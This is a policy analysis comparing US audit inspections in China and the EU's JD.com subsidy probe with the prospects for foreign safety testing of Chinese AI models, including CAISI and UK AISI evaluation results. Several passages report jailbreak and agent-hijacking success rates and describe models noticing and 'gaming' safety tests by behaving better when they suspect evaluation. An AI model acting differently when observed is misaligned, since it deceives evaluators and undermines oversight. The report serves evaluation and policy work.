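On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a "Statement of Protocol" with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. Each side described it in its own statement, and the Congressional Research Service found that the descriptions differed. The table compares both descriptions with what the PCAOB (2022) reported after its first inspections.

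| | American description | Chinese description | PCAOB's report of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB alone decides | The two sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" | The PCAOB chose, without Chinese input or advance notice |
| Place | None named | Hong Kong | Hong Kong |
| Handover of papers | The PCAOB may keep what it needs | Chinese authorities obtain all the papers and pass them on | The PCAOB kept what it needed |
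| Sensitive material | Inspectors see everything, some of it on a view-only basis | The two sides must agree how to use and protect certain data | Inspectors saw complete papers with no redactions |
| Interviews | Direct access to all staff on the audit | Chinese officials take part | Direct access to all staff on the audit |

The Chinese conditions did not necessarily contradict the American ones. Inspectors could choose any audit and still receive the papers from a Chinese official. This arrangement probably also satisfied the approval rule, because the authorities responsible for approving the transfer were making it themselves. The view-only procedure let inspectors read a sensitive page without taking a copy.

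The first round gave little support to outside experts' worry that Beijing would use its role to slow the inspections or steer them away from state-owned companies. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. The team was more than twice the normal size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. They inspected four audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Some of the audits were of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, which Chinese authorities had previously kept closed to inspectors.

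In December the PCAOB withdrew its findings of obstruction. Winston & Strawn explained that this reset the three-year count towards a trading ban. The PCAOB published its inspection reports later. The Accountant quotes its chair as saying that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. In these audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

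The claim of complete access rests on the PCAOB's own account, which does not mention whether Chinese officials sat in on the interviews. But the inspectors found serious faults in seven of eight audits, so evidently no one had cleaned up the files they read. Congress was also watching for any sign that the PCAOB had accepted too lenient a deal.

The PCAOB's chair said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, writing that the law had likely prompted Beijing to reach an agreement.

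Hong Kong's audit regulator also needed documents from the mainland but, unlike the PCAOB, could not threaten companies with delisting. According to Hogan Lovells, its chairman complained that mainland authorities had taken more than a year to supply documents in five separate inquiries, because many offices had to approve each handover. The regulator reached an agreement on faster access about a year after the PCAOB gained its own. A friendly authority using official channels may therefore eventually succeed, but the threat of delisting seems to have got the PCAOB access much faster.

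### China's regulation on foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026 the State Council issued a regulation that lets the government tell companies to ignore certain foreign demands. Its title refers to "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning a foreign state's improper use of its legal powers outside its own territory. *State Council Decree 835*, by the international law firm CMS, analyses the regulation article by article.

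The Ministry of Justice leads the process and consults other departments. It considers whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. It may also consider "other factors", so companies will find it hard to predict which demands it will object to.

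Once the ministry has announced a finding, no organisation or individual may carry out the foreign measure or help others carry it out. A Chinese company that still needs to comply can apply to the ministry for an exemption, stating its reasons and how far it wants to cooperate. As of August 2026, CMS knew of no public example of an exemption.

The consequences come in stages:

- Chinese citizens or organisations that suffer losses can sue anyone who carried out or assisted the foreign measure.
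- The ministry can issue a prohibition order. Breaking one can lead to fines and to restrictions on trade, government contracts, data transfers and travel.
- The government can put foreign organisations and individuals that take part in the measure on a "Malicious Entity List". It can then refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and ban Chinese parties from doing business or sharing data with them.

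Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* treats the ministry's first finding, in May 2026, as a prohibition order. But on CMS's reading, a prohibition order is a separate decision addressed to particular people or companies, and the ministry had not issued any by August. If CMS is right, a company that ignored a finding would at first mainly risk lawsuits and its regulators' displeasure, though the ministry could issue an order at any time.

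In April 2024, European Commission inspectors searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, for evidence of Chinese state subsidies. They asked for the emails of staff in Europe whose mailboxes were on the group's servers in China. According to China Daily (2026), Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law and other Chinese rules.

Nuctech also asked the EU courts to suspend the inspection, and lost twice. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice regarded possible Chinese fines as a financial loss, which does not normally justify suspending a measure. The court found the company's warnings about licence revocations and criminal penalties too uncertain or poorly supported. The danger may have been harder to call uncertain after May 2026, when the justice ministry told companies not to cooperate. By June,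 the General Court had heard Nuctech's main case but had not ruled.

### The JD.com finding

JD.com announced in July 2025 that it would buy Ceconomy, the German company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, for about $2.5 billion. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission examine such takeovers for unfair support from governments outside the EU. In May 2026 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation because it suspected that Chinese subsidies had helped JD.com (*Commission opens in-depth foreign subsidies investigation into JD.com's proposed acquisition of CECONOMY*). JD.com replied that it was paying with private bank loans and its own cash and had received no foreign subsidies for the deal.

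To test that answer, the Commission needed to know the terms of JD.com's financing. According to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the Commission had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case. On 19 August, 83 days after the investigation opened, China's justice ministry declared these cross-border demands unlawful and forbade anyone to assist with them. It also threatened to retaliate if the EU persisted, as Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe* reported.

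The announcement is only a few lines long. A weekly bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) reprints it with an explanation in which the ministry calls the information "extensive" and "unnecessary" but does not identify which requests went too far. The ministry tried to stop information from leaving China but, as CMS points out, did not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover or try to stop the investigation. A bank in Shanghai clearly could not send JD.com's loan files to Brussels, but it was less clear whether JD.com's German lawyers could answer questions using documents they already had.

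The Commission carried on with the case. Days after the finding, JD.com reportedly offered concessions (Van Rompaey, 2026, *JD.com makes commitments in the MediaMarkt acquisition case*). On 3 November the Commission approved the takeover with conditions. It concluded that JD.com had received cheap financing, tax breaks and grants from China that could distort the European market (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*).

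For ten years, JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms and offer its warehousing, delivery and technology services to rival retailers on the same terms. An independent trustee will check that it complies. JD.com planned to complete the purchase on 12 November, according to China Daily's *EU approves JD takeover of Germany's Ceconomy* (2026).

Both governments could be fairly satisfied with this outcome. Beijing had defended its control over records in China, and the Commission had found subsidies anyway. How much the Commission learned from China before or after the finding is not public. But its conditions mostly concern JD.com's conduct in Europe, which the trustee can check without access to a Chinese bank's files. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the approval as a product of constructive dialogue, according to *Chinese business group welcomes EU approval of Germany's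 Ceconomy acquisition* (Chu, 2026).

### Why Beijing gave way only once

The most obvious difference between the two disputes is how much China stood to lose. The American law threatened about 200 companies worth $1.3 trillion, and China could not easily replace American investors. The EU could block one takeover worth $2.5 billion, which would have hurt JD.com far more than the Chinese state. JD.com was involved in both disputes. Beijing negotiated for it when most other large Chinese companies in America also faced delisting, but in the EU dispute, where only JD.com was at risk, Beijing forbade cooperation and left the company to offer concessions.

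The size of the threat is only part of the explanation, because the Americans had also negotiated a protocol with the Chinese regulators that gave the CSRC and the finance ministry a part in every handover. The Commission asked companies and banks for records directly, and in May the commerce ministry accused it of coercing the banks, according to Ma's *Beijing slams ‘abuse of unilateral tools’ in legal blockade against EU probe*. After the August finding, the ministry asked the EU for more government-to-government dialogue. This may have been partly a delaying tactic, since a regulator that has to finish a merger review within months cannot spend years negotiating a protocol. But the request also fits what China had wanted from the Americans since 2019, which was a role for its own officials.

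The Hong Kong venue also helped, because American inspectors could work there without Beijing having to admit them to the mainland. Hong Kong is Chinese territory and so was not neutral, but it has its own legal system, and international accounting firms have offices there. China's data laws restrict transfers from the mainland even to Hong Kong, so the authorities could still check the papers before the inspectors saw them. The Commission had no comparable place to read bank records.

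The two regulators also wanted different information. PCAOB inspectors were checking whether accountants had done their work properly. The Commission was looking for evidence that the Chinese government had violated the EU's standards of fair competition, so any useful document would count against the government that had to release it. Beijing had long accepted in principle that foreign regulators could see audit papers, but in January 2025 it declared the EU's subsidy investigations a trade barrier.

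Each of these differences could help explain the same result, so two cases are not enough to tell which mattered most. The case of Hong Kong's regulator suggests that a regulator with an official channel but no threat gets access slowly. There is no equally good example of a threat without an official channel, because the EU's threat was much smaller than the American one.

### Audit papers and AI models

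The records a foreign testing body might request that are most like audit papers are those of tests a Chinese developer has already run (request 5). A tester can use the logs to check whether the developer asked hard enough questions and scored the answers honestly, much as a PCAOB inspector checks an auditor's evidence. Both kinds of record describe finished work, and the company loses little commercially if an outsider reads them under supervision.

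The PCAOB insisted on choosing the audits itself, and who chooses would matter here too. Suppose the Hangzhou developer has 200 test logs and wants to hide 20 of them. If the developer picks eight to show, the tester will see none of those 20. If the tester picks eight at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is about 58 per cent. The developer would also have a reason to test more carefully, because it could not know which logs the tester would choose.

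The view-only procedure could solve part of the problem with dangerous material. In the earlier example of 5,000 conversations, 50 contained technical details about chemical or biological weapons. Under an agreement with the Chinese authorities, the testers could read those 50 on a screen in Hong Kong and take home only their own assessment of how serious the details were. That would be much better than trusting the developer's count. The procedure would not work for an unpatched software flaw, because the vulnerability rules forbid giving the details to foreigners at all. An expert who has read even a short description may also remember enough to find the flaw again.

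The comparison does not hold for a copy of unreleased weights (request 4). If the PCAOB lost working papers, the audited company would still have its factories and customers, but a developer whose weights leaked would lose control of its product. Testers also have to run a model to test it, so viewing its weights on a screen would not be enough. The nearest equivalent to view-only reading is to let testers use the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers (request 3). Testers in a Hong Kong office could connect to a server in Hangzhou, choose their own questions and interview the engineers, as PCAOB inspectors did with auditors.

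The timing of the audit inspections would be harder to copy for AI models. PCAOB inspectors needed nine weeks for eight audits, which hardly mattered because the companies had already published their accounts. A developer might delay a new model's release for a week or two, but probably not for nine. A protocol that set the procedure for all later models could save time, but the two governments took more than 13 years to get from the CSRC's 2009 rules to the first full audit inspections.

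CAISI and the UK institute work by consent, and they also cannot threaten a penalty comparable to delisting. Congress could create a penalty for refusing a test, for example by barring untested Chinese models from the American market. But this would be a weaker threat than delisting if the models were open-weight, because American users could keep running copies they had already downloaded.

The EU has legal powers over AI developers, and the Commission began enforcing the relevant rules of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Sorainen (2026). The Commission showed in July that it will pursue a company that withholds records, when it formally accused Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, of obstructing a subsidy inspection in Ireland. Simmons & Simmons expect the EU courts' final view of the Nuctech inspection to affect how other EU regulators collect evidence, possibly including those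 that enforce AI law. If the courts let the Commission demand any record that a European office can open, a Chinese developer would have good reason to block its European staff from opening test logs stored in China.

A demand under the AI Act would closely resemble the one in the JD.com case, because a foreign authority would be compelling a Chinese company without going through the Chinese government. The justice ministry could declare the demand unlawful within weeks. It could also threaten to list a private laboratory that tested the model for the Commission, since the Malicious Entity List covers foreign organisations that take part in an unlawful measure.

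The new regulation should not normally apply to a request from CAISI or the UK institute, because inviting a company to take a voluntary test is hardly an exercise of jurisdiction. It might well apply if Congress made testing a condition of doing business in America, as it did with audits. China did not have this regulation in 2022. Its main rules against foreign laws then came from the commerce ministry, ranked below a State Council regulation and carried lighter penalties. If Congress now made the threat over AI models that worked for audit papers, China might order companies not to comply.

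## American tests of Chinese models without Beijing's permission

A foreign government that downloads an open-weight model can test it without asking Beijing or the developer. American audit inspectors, by contrast, needed China's agreement because the papers they wanted were in China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish such evaluations and to report on how widely people use foreign AI.

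### Six assessments in a year

CAISI began with DeepSeek, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them private. It ran the DeepSeek models from their weights on local machines, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

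DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. DeepSeek did worse still on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

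The table gives one hacking result for each of five Chinese models, with an American result on the same test.

| Chinese model | Results published | How the testers ran it | Result | American result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Downloaded weights | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not stated | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Downloaded weights | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5: 71% |
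| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights | 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Before the weights were public | Step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack | Leading models: step 28.5 |

Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond are collections of hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated the 32 per cent figure from part of the test. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one set of school mathematics problems.

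CAISI compares many models at once using a method from psychological testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the results. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

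These scores placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that the model matched American models only two months old. The company may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have been trained on some of the public questions. CAISI's tests included unpublished tasks. A foreign government would learn much less if it had to rely on a developer's own figures.

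CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives the fullest account of how CAISI works. The testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's API. To make sure that they had set the model up properly, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai had published no results on any of these. The model refused most plainly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a browser component. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so the test does not show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

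### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 before they could download it. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They must have used a hosted service, which they do not name. They explain that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

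One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and Kimi K3 completed all of it in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small and badly protected organisations.

The other main test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The institutes did not name the American models, so outsiders cannot easily check the comparison.

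The newest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, covers the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

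Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an independent analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also puts GLM-5.3 close to the leading closed models, estimating that it performs about as well as they did six to seven months earlier. Washington can therefore measure fairly recent hacking abilities without an agreement with Beijing.

### Chinese replies and the political framing

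China's official replies to Washington have mainly concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and added that distillation is common practice in both countries (CSET's translation of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September 2026 three American security agencies repeated the charge in a joint advisory. The foreign ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Neither ministry's reply disputed CAISI's measurements.

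Beijing may see little to gain by disputing these tests. Objecting to foreign tests of downloaded models would fit badly with its promotion of open-source AI, and CAISI's results have also given Chinese developers some good publicity. For example, CAISI largely agreed with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. Developers mostly present their own numbers, which are more favourable than CAISI's.

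American officials have presented their test results in openly political terms. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese company that reads this has good reason to expect that Washington would use anything the company shared against it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited the finding on GLM-5.3 in a joint report that warned American businesses about Chinese models.

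CAISI also tests whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's political messages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English. These results are useful to a newspaper choosing a chatbot, but they do not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Publishing both kinds of result together makes it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the safety findings as propaganda.

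The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has made a related proposal that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横, 2026) translated the think tank's report with a note calling it a product of confrontational thinking, intended to persuade the US government to suppress China.

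Critics have also objected to CAISI's choice of comparisons. In 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. An article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, pointed out that the calculation used API prices and left out users who run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. The safeguards tests are open to a similar objection, because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run alongside them and the Chinese models without any. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's own service may be harder to misuse.

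The technical work nevertheless looks more even-handed than the press release. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing how DeepSeek V4 Pro performed. It then found the model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which weakens the suspicion that it picks tests to make Chinese models look bad. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

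### What a download leaves out

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its test results on 17 July, too late to influence the release. The developer alone decides how much time to allow for checks before a release. Axios reported that in August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but an office that must download the published weights to test a model cannot use such a delay.

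The weights also come without the training data or the developer's own test results. If GLM-5.3 had failed a biological weapons test in July and Z.ai had retrained it before release, CAISI would have no record of the failure. It also wouldn't know if Z.ai was using a stronger model internally.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, which is a growing problem for outside evaluators. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers who have a model's weights can at least study its internal calculations for signs that it suspects a test.

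These tests are possible only while Chinese companies keep publishing their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese laboratories currently do so. But the House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. MOFCOM could also withdraw the automatic licence that its October draft offers for open releases.

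Some important Chinese models, such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, are already closed. In 2025 ByteDance offered the main models behind Doubao, its popular chatbot, only as a service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max. CAISI could test these models through an API, but only on the developer's terms.

The Kimi K3 assessment suggests how much less CAISI would learn. The institutes estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models. They published nothing about the model's knowledge of biology.

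### American models that China cannot download

Chinese evaluators can do much less with the best American models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that, in the institute's experience, the most capable models have consistently been closed. A laboratory in Shanghai can download gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. But gpt-oss solved 49.5 per cent of Cybench, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, so testing it would reveal little about OpenAI's strongest models.

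Officially, Chinese evaluators cannot pay to use many closed American models as other customers can, although an American negotiator might argue otherwise. OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China and began blocking traffic from there in July 2024. Anthropic also excludes China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Both companies forbid customers to use their models for weapons or cyberattacks, so even an eligible customer would need special permission to test for these dangers.

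The blocks can be evaded. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A Chinese state laboratory could probably gain access the same way, but it could hardly publish its test results or bring them to a negotiation.

Testers cannot buy access to a model that is not on general sale. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself, to selected defenders. CAISI tested it with Anthropic's cooperation and with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The model scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. No Chinese institute could expect the same cooperation from Anthropic.

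| | CAISI and a Chinese open-weight model | A Chinese laboratory and a closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloads a copy | Has no access |
| Safeguards | Can train them away | Can only try to get round them with prompts |
| Test questions | Keeps them on its own servers | Sends them to the developer |
| Continued access | Keeps its copy | Can lose its account at any time |
| Unreleased models | Has no access | Has no access |

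China gets some benefit from CAISI's openness, because the published tables include scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 under conditions that a Chinese laboratory could not reproduce. But Beijing has to take those scores on trust, whereas CAISI could check Z.ai's figures itself.

The two governments would therefore enter any talks in unequal positions. Washington has no reason to offer anything in exchange for published weights (request 2) and would mostly want early access to new models and the developers' own test records (requests 3 and 5). If Beijing asked for the same access to weights that CAISI already has, American companies would have to hand over their most valuable property, while Chinese companies would give up only what they had already published.

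American officials could fairly answer that the Chinese companies chose to publish the weights for commercial reasons and that Washington owes them nothing. Beijing could still threaten to stop future releases. Stopping them would hurt CAISI's work within months, because it would be testing outdated models, but Chinese developers would also lose many of the foreign users they published the weights to attract.

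## Whether Beijing would permit access, and what an even exchange could contain

CAISI can download most of the leading Chinese models without permission, so an agreement would have to offer it things that Chinese law protects more closely. The table summarizes the rules for a request from CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, assuming that neither counts as a law enforcement body under the Data Security Law and that the draft export catalogue of October 2026 becomes law unchanged.

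| Request | Main Chinese rules | Whose approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. API access to a released model | Vulnerability rules, if a test finds a new flaw | Nobody's, for an ordinary text API | Free |
| 2. Published weights | None that stop a download | Nobody's | Free |
| 3. Unreleased model on the developer's servers | Secrecy, espionage and vulnerability rules; draft catalogue, if testers see the model's internals | None for text answers in law; several offices in practice | Probably lawful if narrow, but closed without official backing |
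| 4. Copy of unreleased weights | Draft catalogue; Export Control Law | MOFCOM | Licensable on paper, closed in practice |
| 5. Results and logs of Chinese tests | Data, secrecy and vulnerability rules | CAC for important data; the commissioning body for state tests | Company scores mostly free; some logs need clearance; state tests and unpatched flaws closed |
| 6. Test questions and methods | Secrecy law; draft catalogue for some software | Nobody's if published; otherwise MOFCOM or the commissioning body | Mostly free |

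The EU AI Office is in a worse position, because a Chinese company would need approval under Article 36 before giving the office almost anything except published weights.

**Request 1** needs little more than an email to the developer. MOFCOM has said that API access is outside the draft controls even when the model is restricted. The tester should still warn the developer, because the developer must otherwise act against a user who seems to be planning a crime. The tester should also avoid using real software in the hacking tests.

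**Request 2** needs no permission, because the October announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), does not cover technology already in the public domain. The danger is that companies stop publishing. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a newsletter for people who build on Chinese models, the first real sign of a change will probably be how the big Chinese laboratories release their next models, not a sudden ban.

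Request 4, for model weights, is the hardest to imagine Beijing granting. MOFCOM could demand a licence even before the catalogue is final, and few officials would approve giving a rival government weights that China could not take back. Western developers seldom share theirs either, so a foreign negotiator would lose little by dropping this request.

The answer to **Request 5** depends on who paid for the test. A company that ran its own test can probably share the score, but might have to leave out much of the log. If a ministry paid for the test, sharing the results would need the ministry's consent, and it has no obvious reason to agree.

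**Request 6** has better prospects than its subject suggests. Chinese laboratories have already published many of their test questions. The draft could require a licence for the kind of advanced agent software that evaluators use, but Xinhua reports that the ministry plans to grant automatic licences for some activities, including taking part in international standard-setting. A Chinese institute could therefore try to share its testing software through a standards body, which would also give the Chinese government some influence over the result.

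### What the testers would write down

Request 3 matters most to CAISI and the UK institute, because only early access lets them find a danger before the public gets the model. MOFCOM's answer about APIs seems to remove the biggest obstacle. According to the text its spokesperson gave in October, API access falls outside the export rules for *large-model technology*, but this covers only the model, not whatever the model may put in its answers.

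Suppose the UK institute spends two weeks questioning the Hangzhou developer's unreleased model from London, through an API that returns only text, and keeps a copy of every answer. China can do little to enforce its laws against the British testers. The legal risk falls on the developer, which supplied the answers, and on its staff, who are in China.

Most of the answers would cause no trouble. A few could:

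- **Biology and chemistry.** If the model explains how to make a pathogen, the developer may have sent important data abroad without an assessment. If it gives technical data on controlled equipment, the developer may have needed an export licence for the answer, though not for the model.
- **Hacking.** If the model finds a new flaw in real software, its answer may break the vulnerability rules.
- **The final score.** A result showing that the model is far ahead of its rivals, or that it readily helps with weapons, could meet one of the tests for a science and technology secret.

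The British side would also give something up, because its test questions would be stored in the developer's logs in Hangzhou, where Chinese officials could ask to see them. The institute would have to assume that any question it used was no longer secret, and would probably withhold its best ones.

There is probably enough time to test a model before it launches. If the model filing takes about two months, as it does on average in Beijing, the developer has some 40 working days between finishing the model and launching it. The secrecy procedure for doubtful cases takes up to 20 of those days, if the provincial office agrees to use it for a private company. That leaves four weeks for testing, and the UK institute has tested an American model in less than a week. But a dual-use licence can take up to 45 working days, which could use up the whole period.

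So request 3 is probably lawful today if it is limited to text answers and simulated targets, uses no real users' data, and gives the developer the right to see the report before anyone else. But after the Manus order, a developer would be reckless to start without asking. It would have to ask several offices that each have a reason to object, and none is responsible for approving such tests. The request therefore needs a decision from above them, most likely an agreement between governments that names one office to approve tests.

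### Beijing's signals in 2026

Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai, which called for open source and sharing, is weak evidence that Beijing would permit access. He was talking about innovation and growth, and Chinese companies can meet the call by publishing model weights. A remark by MOFCOM's spokesperson in October is more relevant. While presenting the new controls, the spokesperson said that China favoured dialogue and cooperation with all countries, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, to deal with the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

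Beijing has also sought talks with Washington. Before President Trump's visit to China in May, it suggested a formal AI dialogue led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to a source in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The same article noted that neither ministry specialises in AI. By July China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. One of the sources expected Beijing to take a month to decide which ministries' officials to send. Taking that long would fit a government in which no single office is in charge of AI.

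On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week, and said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this with Trump's public position. That same day Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed.

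The summit produced a short written commitment on AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House version next to the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. Neither version mentions testing models.

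Bessent raised testing for the American side in a speech on 10 November, saying the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is close to request 6 but includes no promise of access to a model. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief report that does not explain what the guardrails are. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

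The year's legal changes suggest that Beijing would be less willing to permit access. In April it cancelled the Manus deal and issued its regulation on foreign jurisdiction. It introduced rules on outbound investment in June and published the draft catalogue in October. Each gave officials another way to stop technology or information from leaving China. The testing record is not encouraging either, since every Chinese model in CAISI's published assessments was already available to the public. CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but the public could already use it as a service. This may only be because nobody asked for more access.

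### Refusal or narrow permission

Analysts of Beijing's intentions have mostly considered trade or diplomacy, but their arguments also apply fairly well to safety tests.

Jack Burnham, a China analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that Beijing is increasingly worried about the hacking abilities of its own best models. If he is right, there is good reason to expect refusal, because Beijing would be least willing to show the models that CAISI most wants to see early. According to Gradient Flow, the options that officials discussed in the summer went as far as keeping the most capable future models inside China.

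Beijing could also object on principle. In March a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai examined a draft US rule on chip exports, since withdrawn, under which US officials might have entered foreign data centres to inspect servers and read operating logs. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) called this a direct challenge to the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. The paper made this argument in defence of Europe and Southeast Asia. A Chinese official could make the same objection to a visit to Hangzhou, though less easily to a test that the developer had agreed to.

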